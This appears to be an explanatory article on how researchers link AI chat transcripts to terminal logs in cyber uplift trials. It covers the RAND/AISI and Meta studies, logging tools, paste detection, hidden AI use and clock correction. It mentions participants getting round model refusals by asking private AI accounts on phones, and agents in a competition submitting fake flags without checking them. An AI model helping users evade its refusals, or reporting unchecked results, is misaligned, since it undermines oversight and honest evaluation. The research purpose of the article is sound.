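# Linking AI chat transcripts to terminal activity in cyber uplift trials

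## What cyber uplift trials measure and why the two records are joined

A cyber uplift trial tests whether access to an AI assistant helps people carry out hacking tasks in a closed practice environment. Uplift is the difference in what people achieve with and without this access. Governments and AI developers use these trials to judge how much a chatbot could help someone of modest skill attack a computer network.

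A participant who has an assistant chats with the model in one window and types commands in a terminal in another. Software can keep a time-stamped record of each. The chat transcript holds the participant's prompts and the model's replies, and the terminal log holds the commands and, if the researchers keep it, their output. Joining the two records means going through the commands and files and judging, for each one, whether a particular reply contributed to it. Each recorded judgement is called a link.

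Researchers can report a trial's headline result without linking chat transcripts to terminal activity, by comparing how many people finished a task with the assistant and how many finished without it. Linking the two records can help explain how the assistant helped, or why it didn't. No cyber uplift trial appears to have published a full command-by-command join, so some of the methods for making one have to come from other research.

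*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two uses of the word "uplift". In AI safety, it means an increase in human capability that may create or amplify a risk, while in research on human performance it covers any measurable gain and implies no risk. The guidelines avoid the colloquial label for such studies as a primary term, partly because it leaves the direction of the effect open. This matters in practice because access to a model can also slow people down or mislead them.

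### Shells, flags and attack chains

A shell is a program that passes typed commands to the operating system, and a terminal is the window where a person types them. For example, `ls` lists the files in a folder, and `cat notes.txt` prints the contents of `notes.txt`. Security testers also run much of their software from a shell, so a terminal log gives a fairly full account of what someone tried and in what order. It doesn't include what they did elsewhere, such as in a browser.

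Trials often use capture-the-flag challenges, or CTFs, as tasks. A CTF is a practice hacking task in a closed environment, which a participant solves by finding a hidden string of text called the flag. In an example far easier than a real challenge, the flag might be in one of three hundred text files, and the participant could find it with the command `grep -r "flag" .`, which searches every file in a folder for a word. Flags make scoring simple, since a participant either submits the right string or doesn't, but they don't show how the participant found it. In this example, someone who opened the files one by one would submit the same string as someone who pasted the command from a chatbot.

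An attack chain is a series of steps that make up one simulated attack, such as finding the machines on a network, finding a weakness in one of them, and using it to get in. Each step depends on earlier ones, which makes results harder to interpret. A participant who never gets past the first step produces no evidence about the third, whether or not they had an assistant.

It also means that the same amount of help can look large or go unnoticed, depending on how hard the chain is. Suppose a chain has four steps, people pass each one independently with the same probability, and the assistant raises that probability by ten percentage points. If the probability rises from 70 to 80 per cent, completion of the whole chain goes from 24 to 41 per cent. If it rises from 30 to 40 per cent, completion goes from 0.8 to 2.6 per cent, and a trial with eighty people in each group would average fewer than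 one finisher without the assistant and about two with it.

### Why chance decides who gets the assistant

NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition on the commercial hacking-practice platform Hack The Box, produced the kind of comparison a trial has to avoid. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, 1,337 human-only teams and 156 AI-agent teams registered. Among the teams that attempted at least one challenge (958 human, 120 AI), roughly 73 per cent of the AI teams finished one or more, against 46 per cent of the human teams. The 27-point gap does not isolate the AI's contribution, because teams that entered with a working AI agent may well have been more experienced or more motivated than the average team without one.

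Researchers randomly assign participants to work with the assistant (the AI arm) or without it (the control arm). This spreads skill, patience and earlier practice about equally across the arms, and a statistical test accounts for the imbalance that chance can still produce. The difference in outcomes between the arms estimates the effect of access to the assistant.

Because the arms are defined by access, a participant who never opens the chat window still counts as a member of the AI arm. Control participants, meanwhile, may get some AI help that nobody intended. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now build AI into their results, and that control participants may consult commercial AI tools after hours, especially if the study pays bonuses for performance. Both problems can shrink the measured difference between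 the arms, even if the assistant is just as useful to those who use it.

### RAND's trial for the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, commissioned RAND, a US nonprofit research institution, to run a randomised trial with people below the level of expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with access to AI tools. The challenges covered network operations, operating system exploitation, and vulnerability discovery and exploitation, and included three end-to-end attack chains. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

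Estimates of uplift in completing the three chains were generally statistically insignificant at every skill level, so the data could not rule out an effect of zero. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. This is weak evidence that the assistant was useless, because there is little room for a difference to appear when completion rates in both arms are close to zero.

On the easiest chain, the uplift, or the completion rate with AI minus the rate without it, was 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues treat the larger uplift for novices as limited evidence, and possibly an instance of the "skill-levelling" found in other studies, where assistance helps the least skilled most.

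Eighteen points sounds like a lot, and a small trial can still fail to tell it from nothing. Take 40 novices in each arm, and suppose that 30 per cent finish without the assistant and 48 per cent with it. (These inputs are invented for illustration; the public summary gives only the difference.) The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{40} + \frac{0.48 \times 0.52}{40}} \approx 0.107,$$

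or about 11 points, and the usual 95 per cent interval runs from roughly −3 to +39 points. On numbers like these, a modest harm and a very large benefit both remain possible.

For novices, uplift was strongest on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to "execution" uplift, which would improve performance across all the tasks. They interpret it as a sign that access gave people some combination of basic skills and motivation to carry on. These are different kinds of help, but a table of completed questions would look the same whether a novice learned from the model what a network scan is, or already half-knew and kept going because the model seemed encouraging.

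The speed results are similar but less certain. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison also covers only finishers, who were not a random subset of participants. If the assistant helped some slower novices finish who would otherwise have given up, they would lower the AI arm's average speed, and the true speedup for an individual would be larger than 2.2 times. Some other mixes of finishers would make 2.2 an overestimate.

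Half of the participants with AI access had the model refuse a request. Of those, 40 per cent, or one in five of the whole AI arm, needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues conclude that refusals reduced efficiency. Knowing what participants did next, such as rephrasing, asking for something smaller or going back to a search engine, would help to show how much each refusal slowed them down.

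In the public summary, Aguirre and colleagues do not state what chat or terminal data they collected or how they analysed it. The refusal counts could have come from either saved transcripts or a questionnaire at the end.

How far these results generalize depends on the models tested. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, note that participants used the 2025 models as chatbots and had eight hours for the harder challenges, which an agent (an AI system that runs commands itself) later solved in under an hour each. By December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two newer OpenAI models had compromised a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, working alone and with their safeguards switched off. AISI did not measure how much those models could help a human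 attacker. The RAND trial remains relevant to that question, although its participants used 2025 assistants.

### An earlier study at Meta

Meta ran a smaller study two years earlier, as part of the safety testing of its Llama 3 models. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the study's 62 participants, all Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half with technical backgrounds outside security. Each spent an hour on a Hack The Box challenge with search engines but no language model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty, in which they were encouraged to use Llama 3 405B through a chat interface.

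The researchers scored progress through four phases:

- network reconnaissance, or finding out what is on the network
- vulnerability identification, or finding a weakness
- vulnerability exploitation, or using the weakness to get in
- privilege escalation, or gaining wider rights on the machine

Novices completed 22 per cent more phases with the model and took about 9 minutes and 12 seconds less per phase. Experts completed 6 per cent fewer phases with the model but took 1 minute and 44 seconds less per phase. None of these differences was statistically significant. No novice finished all the phases in either hour. Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was marginal and inconsistent, and acknowledged that the study could detect only large effects because its participants varied so much.

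The main weakness is the order of the two hours. Everyone worked without the model first, so anything they learned in the first hour could improve their results in the second, and that improvement would be attributed to the model. Other influences worked against the model. Wan and colleagues mention that the second hour sometimes ran into participants' meetings, and that people hesitated to interrupt the model because they wanted to leave complete output for the study's observers. The totals don't show which influence was stronger.

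A crossover design keeps differences in task difficulty from being mistaken for the effect of having an assistant. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of people repairing software vulnerabilities, gives each participant two evaluation tasks to solve by hand and two to solve with an assistant. It divides participants into two groups so that every task is done both with and without the assistant.

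In the Meta study, Wan and colleagues print an exchange in which a participant asks about known weaknesses in a model of office printer, and what port 161 is. The model took 37.2 seconds to generate a reply of 591 tokens (the word fragments in which language models produce text). Ten such replies would take about six minutes of a one-hour stage. The printed exchange does not include what the participant typed into the terminal afterwards, if anything, so a reader cannot tell whether the reply helped.

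### What a comparison of completion rates leaves open

Five people in the AI arm who fail at the second step of a chain look the same in a table of completion rates, even if they failed for different reasons. One might never have asked the model about that step, while another asked and was refused. A third might have ignored sound advice, and a fourth might have followed wrong advice. The fifth might have followed sound advice but mistyped the command, then taken the error message to mean that the idea was bad.

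These differences affect how to act on the result. A better model would raise uplift if wrong advice was the obstacle, but might change little if people disregarded good advice. If refusals held people back, removing the safeguards would change the measured uplift. Aguirre and colleagues recommend focusing measurement on bottleneck tasks, where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. To explain why a step is a bottleneck, researchers need to know what people asked when they reached it, what answers they received, and what they did next.

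A success result doesn't show how much a participant used the model. Someone in the AI arm who finished may have relied on it at every step, or may have asked it one question in the first ten minutes and closed the window. Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. One of Meta's experienced participants complained that the model "often decreased efficiency by trying to be more helpful than it needed to be", while inexperienced ones reported less mental effort and a feeling of learning faster. An average effect near zero could mean that the tool does nothing, or that it helps some people about as much as it hinders others.

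*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) makes the same case in biology, arguing for research into how uplift works and how different people interact with AI systems. For example, if younger and older people use the systems in fundamentally different ways, their potential for uplift may also differ.

Hacking is easier to record in detail than laboratory work because so much of it passes through a keyboard. The *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025) datasets synchronise keystroke logs, shell histories and operating system events from people attacking a realistic company network built for practice. Researchers running an uplift trial must also record the chat and work out which parts of it related to the commands.

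### Three questions about one command

Suppose a reply contains the command from the easy challenge above, `grep -r "flag" .`, and a minute later the participant types `grep -ri "flag" notes`. The added `i` makes the search ignore capitalization, and `notes` limits it to one folder. Three separate questions remain about the link between these commands, even though it looks obvious, and they can have different answers.

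The first question is where the text came from, or its provenance. Most of the characters match the reply, and the participant changed two details. Comparing the text with the reply largely answers this question. But a match doesn't show what difference the reply made, since many people who know a command by heart still paste it to save typing.

Either the participant or the model may have chosen the step that a command carries out. If the participant asked how to search every file in a folder for a word, they had already decided to search, and the model supplied only the wording. If they asked for any idea of what to do next, the model supplied the plan as well. The command in the terminal log is identical in both cases, so researchers have to work out who chose the step from the chat and from what the participant was doing before they asked.

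The counterfactual is what the same participant would have done without the assistant, and they might have taken the same step anyway. Someone who had run a similar search twenty minutes earlier, before opening the chat, would very probably have run this one too. A novice who had been opening files one at a time might have found the flag eventually, or given up.

The model can also influence a command that the participant wrote. For example, a participant might read the model's explanation of how file searches work, close the chat, and write a command that shares hardly any text with the reply. The command's provenance is the participant, but the idea came from the model, and the participant might never have taken the step without it.

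Attribution here means crediting progress to the assistant or to the participant, and it depends on all three answers. (Security writers also use the word for identifying who is behind an attack.) The first question is the easiest to answer because it involves comparing text, but its answer doesn't settle the other two. The third is the hardest because each participant does the task only once, with or without the assistant, so no log shows what they would have done in the other condition. A control arm shows how often comparable people took the step without help, but this is a group average and doesn't identify which members of the AI arm would have managed on their own.

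## Recording the chat, the terminal and what passes between them

Researchers can answer these questions only if they set up recording before the participant starts, because a discarded reply or an early draft of a script can't be recovered unless software saved it at the time. They have no standard set of tools for this. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that researchers develop tools to collect and analyse data on offensive cyber uplift, and one of the better-documented recorders of hacking commands comes from training sessions held before ChatGPT existed.

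### The chat

The easiest way to get a full chat transcript is to build the chat page. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, the study of vulnerability repair, participants use a web application that the researchers developed. It supplies the assistant and the faulty code, runs the participants' code, and logs their activity. A trial that sends people to a company's public chat site depends on what the company lets it export, which may leave out button clicks and when each reply began to appear.

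Prompts can include images. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week laboratory trial in which 60 per cent of the participants with AI access uploaded them. In a hacking trial, a participant might upload a screenshot of an error message and ask "what does this mean?" A text-only transcript would include the question but not the error message.

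The transcript should also record the exact model version that produced each reply. Hong and colleagues let participants switch freely between models from three companies and added new models as they came out, so a record of each participant's model on the first day would soon have been wrong.

Versions can change without notice, too. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of running uplift studies. One, who was working on a cybersecurity study, had noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests although its name hadn't changed, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If this happens during a trial, early and late participants use different assistants under the same name. Changes to the safety filters, attached tools or system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) can also affect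 results, so researchers should save those settings as well.

Chat interfaces usually stream a reply, showing it piece by piece as the model generates it. In the exchange that Meta's researchers printed, the model took 37.2 seconds to finish. Suppose a participant had run a command from the reply's opening lines ten seconds in. If the transcript recorded only when the reply ended, the command would appear to come 27 seconds before the advice. The start time would show that the participant could already have been reading the reply, and a time for each piece of text would show whether the command was on the screen yet.

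Many interfaces also let people edit a prompt or ask for a new answer to the same one. A participant might copy a command from the first answer, then ask for another because they dislike the explanation. If the transcript keeps only the second answer, it won't show where the command came from. The software therefore has to keep every version and record when the participant replaced it.

Chat pages often put a copy button beside each block of code. A click on it shows which block the participant copied, but not whether they used the code. Some people instead select text with the mouse and copy it with the keyboard. A log of button clicks doesn't include these copies, but the chat page can record them too.

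### The terminal

Researchers can record a terminal in at least four ways, and the same action looks different in each. Suppose the participant from the earlier example pastes `grep -r "flag" .` from a reply, changes it to `grep -ri "flag" notes` before pressing Enter, and gets two lines of results.

| Record | What it holds for this action | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Shell history | `grep -ri "flag" notes` | The paste, the edit, the results and, by default, the time |
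| Command hook | The same line, with the time, folder and machine | The paste, the edit and the results |
| Session recording with keystrokes | The pasted text, each keystroke of the edit, and the results | A ready-made list of commands |
| Record of started programs | `grep`, started with the arguments `-ri`, `flag` and `notes` | The quotation marks, the paste, the edit and the results |

Bash, a widely used Linux shell, keeps a command history mainly so that people can recall earlier commands with the up arrow. The history is easy to collect but often incomplete. Bash normally writes it to disk only when the shell closes, so a crash can erase an hour of commands. On many systems it also omits consecutive repeats and any line that starts with a space. Participants can also edit the file.

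A hook is a short piece of code that the shell runs automatically at a set moment. In *Toolset for Collecting Shell Commands and Its Application in Hands-on Cybersecurity Training* (2021), Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues describe a hook built on a Bash setting that takes effect after Bash reads a command and before Bash runs it. The hook sends the command to the machine's system log, which immediately forwards it to a central server, so a participant who tampers with the local copy can't reach the forwarded one. They used the hook in four training sessions, where 50 trainees entered 4,439 commands.

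In one sample record, the user `root` on a machine named `attacker` enters `nmap --help`, which prints the instructions for a network scanner. The record includes the time (08:09:25 on 3 July 2020), the folder (`/home`), the machine's network address, the type of command, and the number of the sandbox, which is the closed copy of the practice network that each trainee receives. The sandbox number stands in for the trainee's identity, so if a team shares a sandbox, the log can't show who typed what. Putting records from different machines in order also requires their clocks to agree.

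The logs include a command type because Metasploit, a program for choosing and running ready-made attacks, has its own prompt. An ordinary Bash hook would record that someone opened Metasploit but not what they typed inside it. Švábenský and colleagues extended their logging to cover Metasploit, which accounted for 1,318 of the commands, or about 30 per cent. Database clients and the Python interpreter also have their own prompts, and each would need similar logging.

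The hook must also run on the machine where the participant is typing. The toolset covers every machine in the sandbox that a trainee logs in to. But a shell that someone opens by exploiting a weakness often isn't an ordinary interactive Bash session, and the hook may not run there. A log could then be nearly complete up to the break-in but contain none of the later steps of the attack chain.

Because the hook runs before the command does, it can't record the output or whether the command worked. The toolset also doesn't record when the command finished. *Student Assessment in Cybersecurity Training Automated by Pattern Mining and Clustering* (Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, 2022) analyses 8,834 commands from 113 trainees. In 72 per cent of cases, a long time passed between a trainee's first use of the network scanner and their move to another tool, but the missing data made it hard to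 tell whether the scanner was difficult to use or the scans were slow. A second hook, which runs when the shell is ready for the next command, could help to distinguish these explanations by recording the finishing time and any error code.

The toolset doesn't cover graphical programs either. If a participant follows the model's advice to view a page's source code in the browser and finds a password there, the next entry in the command log may be a successful login with no visible preparation.

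Session recording fills many of these gaps by saving the terminal's output and, if the researchers choose, every keystroke. Švábenský and colleagues decided against it in 2021 because keystrokes were too fine-grained for their purpose and someone would have to reconstruct the commands from them. That was reasonable for teachers who wanted to know which tools students struggled with, but keystrokes are worth the extra work when linking a terminal log to a chat, because they show how a participant altered the model's command before running it. The output is useful too, because participants often paste error messages back into the chat, and finding the same error in the terminal identifies the command they were asking about. Two other training platforms, Labtainers and DETERLab, have captured both terminal input and output.

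The operating system can also log every program that starts, including programs launched by a script or run from a shell without a hook. This log misses commands that the shell carries out itself, such as `cd`, which changes folder. It also records each command after the shell has processed it, so in the folder with three hundred text files, `grep flag *.txt` becomes `grep flag` followed by three hundred file names. The logged command is then much less similar to the model's text than the command the participant typed. Researchers therefore do better to combine records, as the GAMBiT experiments did.

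### Scripts and file snapshots

Longer code rarely appears on the command line. Suppose the model writes a 60-line Python script. The participant opens an editor, pastes the script, saves it as `search.py` and types `python3 search.py`. The terminal log then contains only the commands that opened the editor and ran the script. Software that compares the log with the chat would match at most the 17 characters of the run command and miss the script itself.

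Corrections go unrecorded in the same way. If the script fails, the participant might paste the error into the chat, replace ten lines with the model's new version, and run the script again. The hook would log `python3 search.py` twice, and a shell history that omits repeats could show it only once, but neither would show that the script had changed.

To recover the code, researchers need file snapshots, which are copies of a file at successive moments. The best times to take them are at every save and every run. Taking one every minute is simpler but can miss the version that exactly matches the AI's reply. If the participant pastes the script at 10:01:05 and has rewritten half of it by 10:01:50, the 10:02 snapshot contains only the edited script. A snapshot at each run also links a version of the code to the command that ran it.

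Differences between snapshots also show how the code grew. If sixty lines appear between two saves ten seconds apart, they almost certainly came from a paste or another file. If they appear over half an hour, with spelling mistakes that come and go, the participant seems to have typed them, but may have been copying from another screen.

In *Helpful or Harmful?*, participants submit their repaired code through the web application, and can run tests and resubmit within a 30-minute limit. The researchers can therefore save each version when it is submitted. Saving versions is harder in an attack exercise, where people write files on several machines, or on their own laptop before uploading them.

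### Detecting pasted text

The time between commands does not reliably show whether someone pasted a command. Švábenský and colleagues found near-zero gaps in their 2021 data both when trainees pasted a command and when they pressed the up arrow to repeat one. A recording of terminal input can distinguish pasting from repeating.

Many terminal programs support bracketed paste. When the shell turns it on, the terminal puts a short invisible code before and after any pasted text. The codes make the shell treat pasted line breaks as text, so a pasted command doesn't run until the user presses Enter. The shell then discards the codes, so they don't appear in the command history or get passed to a hook, and recording software has to capture them before they reach the shell. A pair of these codes is good evidence of a paste, because recalling an old command doesn't produce them. Their absence is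 weaker evidence of typing, because some programs with their own prompts never turn the feature on.

Researchers can also identify likely pastes by looking for characters that arrive faster than anyone types. A fast typist, at 100 words a minute, enters about eight characters a second and needs almost five seconds for a 40-character command, while a paste delivers it almost at once. This test works on recorded keystrokes but not on screen output, because a recalled command also appears on the screen all at once. Short bursts are unreliable evidence of pasting if the participant uses a terminal in a web browser, because a one-second network delay can bunch about eight ordinary keystrokes together.

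Both methods show that someone moved text into the terminal, but not where they got it. A participant who pastes `grep -r "flag" .` could have copied it from the model's reply, a forum, their own notes, or further up in the same terminal. To identify the source, researchers have to record the copy as well as the paste. A chat page can log the text someone copies from it, and a browser-based terminal can log the text they paste. If the two are identical, the reply is the likely source. Software that monitors the computer's clipboard can make this nearly certain by showing that the participant copied nothing else in between.

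Even then, the command may not have originated with the model. The participant could have found it on a forum, pasted it into the chat to ask whether it was safe, and copied it from a reply that repeated it. Clipboard records would trace the command to the reply, but the preceding prompt would show that the participant already had it.

People can also read a command in a reply and type it themselves, which produces no copy or paste, so counting pastes underestimates how much text came from the model. The error is probably largest for short commands, since few people would retype a 60-line script.

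### Help outside the record

None of these records covers participants' own phones. After a refusal, someone in the AI arm could put the same question to a private AI account on their phone and type in the answer. The study's records would show a refusal, a pause and then a correct command, and an analyst would probably conclude that the participant solved the problem alone. Control participants can use their phones in the same way, which would shrink the measured uplift.

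Web searches cause a similar problem. *Helpful or Harmful?* allows web access both with and without the assistant. If the same command appears on a forum and in the assistant's reply, an analyst who has only the chat transcript will tend to credit the assistant. A browser history helps, but it shows which pages someone opened, not what they read there. The address of a search page also doesn't show whether the results included an AI-written summary.

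Hong and colleagues took several steps to keep control participants from using AI in their biology trial. They supplied laptops and phones, and blocked known AI tools, including search-engine summaries, on the devices and the network. Participants could read forums but not post on them, and had no email or messaging. The two arms worked in separate rooms or areas, and the researchers kept chat logs and search histories. In the exit survey, 4 of the 76 control participants reported occasional AI use. Excluding those four didn't change any of the conclusions, but others may have used AI without reporting it. Only five people in the control arm completed the main sequence of tasks, so a few unreported users could have made a real difference to the results.

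The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested several of the same controls, and an "amnesty" period after the study when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Several also stressed incentives to comply, although the bonuses that make a hacking trial more realistic can weaken those incentives.

Some practitioners remove participants who break the rules, which can create a new bias. If participants cheat mostly when they are stuck, removing them leaves a more capable control arm and shrinks the measured uplift. Reporting the results with and without these participants, as Hong and colleagues did, at least shows how much removing them matters.

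A terminal log alone can't establish that a trainee got outside help. Švábenský and colleagues (2022) describe a trainee who ran one tool 24 times in about five minutes, with various wrong settings, then stopped for four minutes and entered a correct command. They suggest that the trainee had probably gone to find help. That seems likely, but the log doesn't show what kind. Trainees could use built-in hints and any source on the internet, and this one might equally have spent the four minutes reading the manual.

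Competition organisers face this problem on a much larger scale. Carnegie Mellon University's CyLab institute runs picoCTF, a hacking competition for students and independent learners that drew 14,286 participants in 2026. The platform doesn't record which tools people use on their own computers, so Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in the CyLab white paper *Skill or Shortcut?*, infer AI use from results and solve times. The median time to the first solve of a hard challenge was between 40 and 340 minutes in each of the previous five years, and fell to 5 minutes in 2026. This figure depends on the fastest team for each challenge, but the average solve rate for hard challenges also rose, from between 5 and 7 per cent to more than 18 per cent.

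Kearns and colleagues argue against three other explanations. They say that the challenges hadn't become easier, and that leaked answers don't explain the fast solves, because leaks usually produce a late cluster of solves among weaker teams, whereas in 2026 the fast solves began as soon as the competition opened. They also reject a stronger intake as the explanation, because returning competitors were doing less well than before. Of those who came back before AI tools were widely available, 84 per cent improved their percentile rank, compared with 41 per cent of those who came back after 2023. This last argument is weak, because an influx of strong newcomers would also lower returning competitors' percentile ranks.

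AI use is still the most plausible explanation for such a sudden change. But the evidence covers thousands of people as a group, and doesn't show whether a given participant used AI on a given challenge. In a trial with eighty people in the control arm, one very fast solve could mean that the participant cheated or that they were skilled.

Agent use was easier to detect than chatbot use. The platform logged wrong flags arriving faster than a person could submit them, and some participants told CyLab that their agents had taken fake flags from outside websites and submitted them without checking. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice and types in the answer leaves no such pattern. Kearns and colleagues treat the evidence on agents as preliminary.

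The NeuroGrid competition instead had AI-agent teams register separately. According to Help Net Security, these teams worked through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. Registration identifies the teams that declare an agent, but a team could register as human-only and still use a chatbot on another screen.

Researchers may find traces of undeclared AI use afterwards on machines they control. Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, notes that applications such as Claude Code and Codex leave logs of prompts on the computers that run them. These logs would help researchers detect the use of a private account on a study laptop, but not on a phone.

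Researchers could close most of these gaps by locking participants into a single machine with no web access, but this would make the exercise less like a real attack. Guarino, Kelle and colleagues (2025) faced a similar trade-off when building practice networks for five studies of hackers, as they describe in *Challenges and Solutions in Using Virtual Testbeds to Study Hacker Cognitive Constraints*. They wanted an open, realistic setting, but also had to guide people towards the tasks that would produce useful data.

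### Consent and secrets

Participants need to know what the software records, and agree to it, before they start. In the 2021 study, Švábenský and colleagues obtained informed consent, used generic usernames, and checked the logged commands by hand for personal information. They found that one student had typed his real university login.

More detailed recorders capture more passwords and other secrets. The 2021 hook doesn't record what people type in response to a prompt, so it misses a password entered at a login screen. A keystroke recorder captures that password even though the screen doesn't show it, and a clipboard monitor captures anything participants copy from a password manager. Study accounts with disposable passwords remove much of this risk, as long as participants don't check their own email on the same machine.

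## Putting both records on one timeline

The chat transcript and the terminal log usually come from different computers, which label the participant differently and whose clocks may not match. To join the records, researchers match each chat account to a machine, estimate the difference between the clocks, and correct the times. They then split the session into episodes, each covering the chat and terminal activity for one subtask. For each command, they list the earlier replies that could have prompted it. Most of these methods come from cybersecurity training, digital forensics and intrusion detection research.

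### Matching accounts to machines

Researchers need a list of each participant's chat account and sandbox, with the start and end times of each assignment. Usernames in the terminal log are little help, because every participant in a set of identical sandboxes may appear as `root`. Suppose a participant's sandbox crashes at 11:20 and she moves to a spare one. Without the assignment times, researchers would be unable to attribute her later commands to anyone, or would attribute them to whoever used the spare sandbox that morning.

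When several people log in under the same username, the log needs another identifier to tell them apart. Kolodziej (2022) handles this in a mailing-list post, *how to log bash commands*, by recording the fingerprint of each person's SSH key, a short code that identifies the digital key they log in with. He also had to change a setting to keep the fingerprint when someone switched to administrator rights, which people do often in a hacking exercise.

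Even a perfect list of keys doesn't show who was helping whom. One teammate may ask the model a question and read the answer aloud while another types, so it makes sense to search every team member's chat for possible sources of a command. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave each participant in a 24-hour university competition a separate account for a chat assistant that logged its use. But only 41 of the 95 competitors joined the study, so some teams may have included people whose chats the researchers never saw.

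### Estimating the clock offset

A practice network often has no internet connection, so its machines can't check their clocks against a public time server. Even machines that are connected can have the wrong time. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a review of how intrusion detectors handle time, cites a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers in which only about 74 per cent had clocks within ten seconds of a reference clock.

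The simplest way to estimate the offset is to have the participant's machine request the time from the chat server. Suppose it sends the request at 09:59:20.0 by its own clock and receives the reply at 09:59:20.2, and the timestamp in the reply is 10:00:00.1. The server probably generated that timestamp about halfway through the exchange, at 09:59:20.1 on the machine's clock. The machine's clock is therefore about 40 seconds behind, with an error of at most 0.1 seconds, half the duration of the exchange.

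If nobody made this check, the logs may still contain enough evidence to estimate the offset between the two clocks. Forensic investigators do something similar with computers they can examine only after the event. *Was the clock correct?* (Vanini, Hargreaves and colleagues, 2024) lists tampering, natural drift and malfunction as reasons a clock may be wrong, and explores the use of time anchors, which are events whose time investigators know independently.

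In an uplift trial, text copied between the chat and the terminal can show roughly how far apart their clocks are. Suppose a participant copies a command from the chat at 11:00:20 by the server's clock, and it reaches the terminal at 10:59:45 by the machine's clock. The paste can't have come before the copy, so the machine's clock is at least 35 seconds behind. If the terminal then prints an error at 11:00:10 and the participant sends that error to the chat at 11:00:55, the machine's clock is at most 45 seconds behind. More exchanges like these narrow the range.

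A central log server provides another way to check the offset if it uses the same clock as the chat server. The difference between a record's arrival time and the machine's timestamp is the offset plus any delay in transit, so the smallest difference in the session is the best estimate of the offset. The average would be less reliable because late records would inflate it. The toolset that Švábenský and colleagues built, for example, holds records in memory when the connection drops and forwards them later, so a few could arrive many minutes late.

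One correction may not be enough for a whole session. If the offset is 40 seconds at the start and 52 seconds four hours later, the correction should probably grow by about three seconds an hour. If someone resets a clock partway through, the periods before and after the reset need separate corrections. Each machine on the practice network also needs its own correction. Time zones can add an error of exactly an hour. In the toolset's sample record, the line on the local machine has no time zone, while the copy in central storage includes "+01:00".

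Heinzl and Nissl point out that a fixed offset leaves the order of events on each machine intact, as long as its clock never runs backwards. Correcting the offset matters when researchers compare one machine with another, or with the chat. Even after correction, if the machine's times are accurate to within three seconds and the chat server's to within one, researchers can tell whether a machine event came before a chat event only if their times differ by more than four seconds. Researchers should keep the original times so that they can redo the correction if they find a better estimate of the offset.

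### One session before and after correction

In an invented session, the machine's clock runs 40 seconds behind the chat server's. A reply that ends at 10:02:31 server time contains two commands: `find /var/www -name "*.bak"`, which searches a website's folder for backup files, and `ls -la`, which lists everything in the current folder. It also advises the participant, in words, to look for encoded text.

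The participant runs both commands, then runs `base64 -d` on one of the backup files, which decodes Base64, a common text format, and `su web`, which switches to the `web` user account. Latency is the time between the end of a reply and the action linked to it. The table gives the latency for each command as if the reply had prompted all four.

| Command | Machine time | Corrected time | Latency without correction | Corrected latency |
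|---|---|---|---|---|
| `find /var/www -name "*.bak"` | 10:02:16 | 10:02:56 | −15 s | 25 s |
| `ls -la` | 10:03:05 | 10:03:45 | 34 s | 1 min 14 s |
| `base64 -d /var/www/site/config.bak` | 10:03:40 | 10:04:20 | 1 min 9 s | 1 min 49 s |
| `su web` | 10:09:30 | 10:10:10 | 6 min 59 s | 7 min 39 s |

Without the correction, the `find` command seems to come 15 seconds before the model's advice. An analyst might conclude that the participant thought of the search independently and the model repeated it. After the correction, the command comes 25 seconds after the advice, so the participant could have copied it.

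Participants can act on a streamed reply before it ends, so a negative latency doesn't always mean that a clock is wrong. In this session, researchers might have attributed the −15 seconds to early reading and missed the clock error, which is a good reason to measure the offset before looking at individual commands.

### Start times, finish times and parallel terminals

Some terminal logs record when a command finished instead of when it started. According to the GNU Bash manual, Bash runs the commands in a setting called `PROMPT_COMMAND` just before it prints each prompt. By then the previous command has normally finished. Atomic Object's *How (and Why) to Log Your Entire Bash History* gives a logging recipe that uses this setting to record the current time.

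The difference is negligible for `ls`, which finishes almost at once, but it can be large for a network scan. Suppose a reply at 10:59:30 suggests a scan, and the participant starts one at 11:00 that takes nine minutes. The log records the scan at its finish time, 11:09. The reply that prompted it then looks nine and a half minutes old, and a reply from 11:05 explaining how to read scan results looks like the more likely source.

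Kolodziej noticed this problem and took the starting time from Bash's own history instead. Švábenský and colleagues avoid it by using a hook that runs before the command does. If a log has only finishing times, researchers can still narrow down when a command started. In a single terminal, a foreground command can't start until the previous one finishes, so it must have started between the two finishing times.

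Prompt hooks can also log a command when nobody has typed one. Kolodziej's hook logged a command a second time when he logged out and back in, because it ran before he had entered anything new. If the model had mentioned the same command shortly before the login, the duplicate would look like a response to the model.

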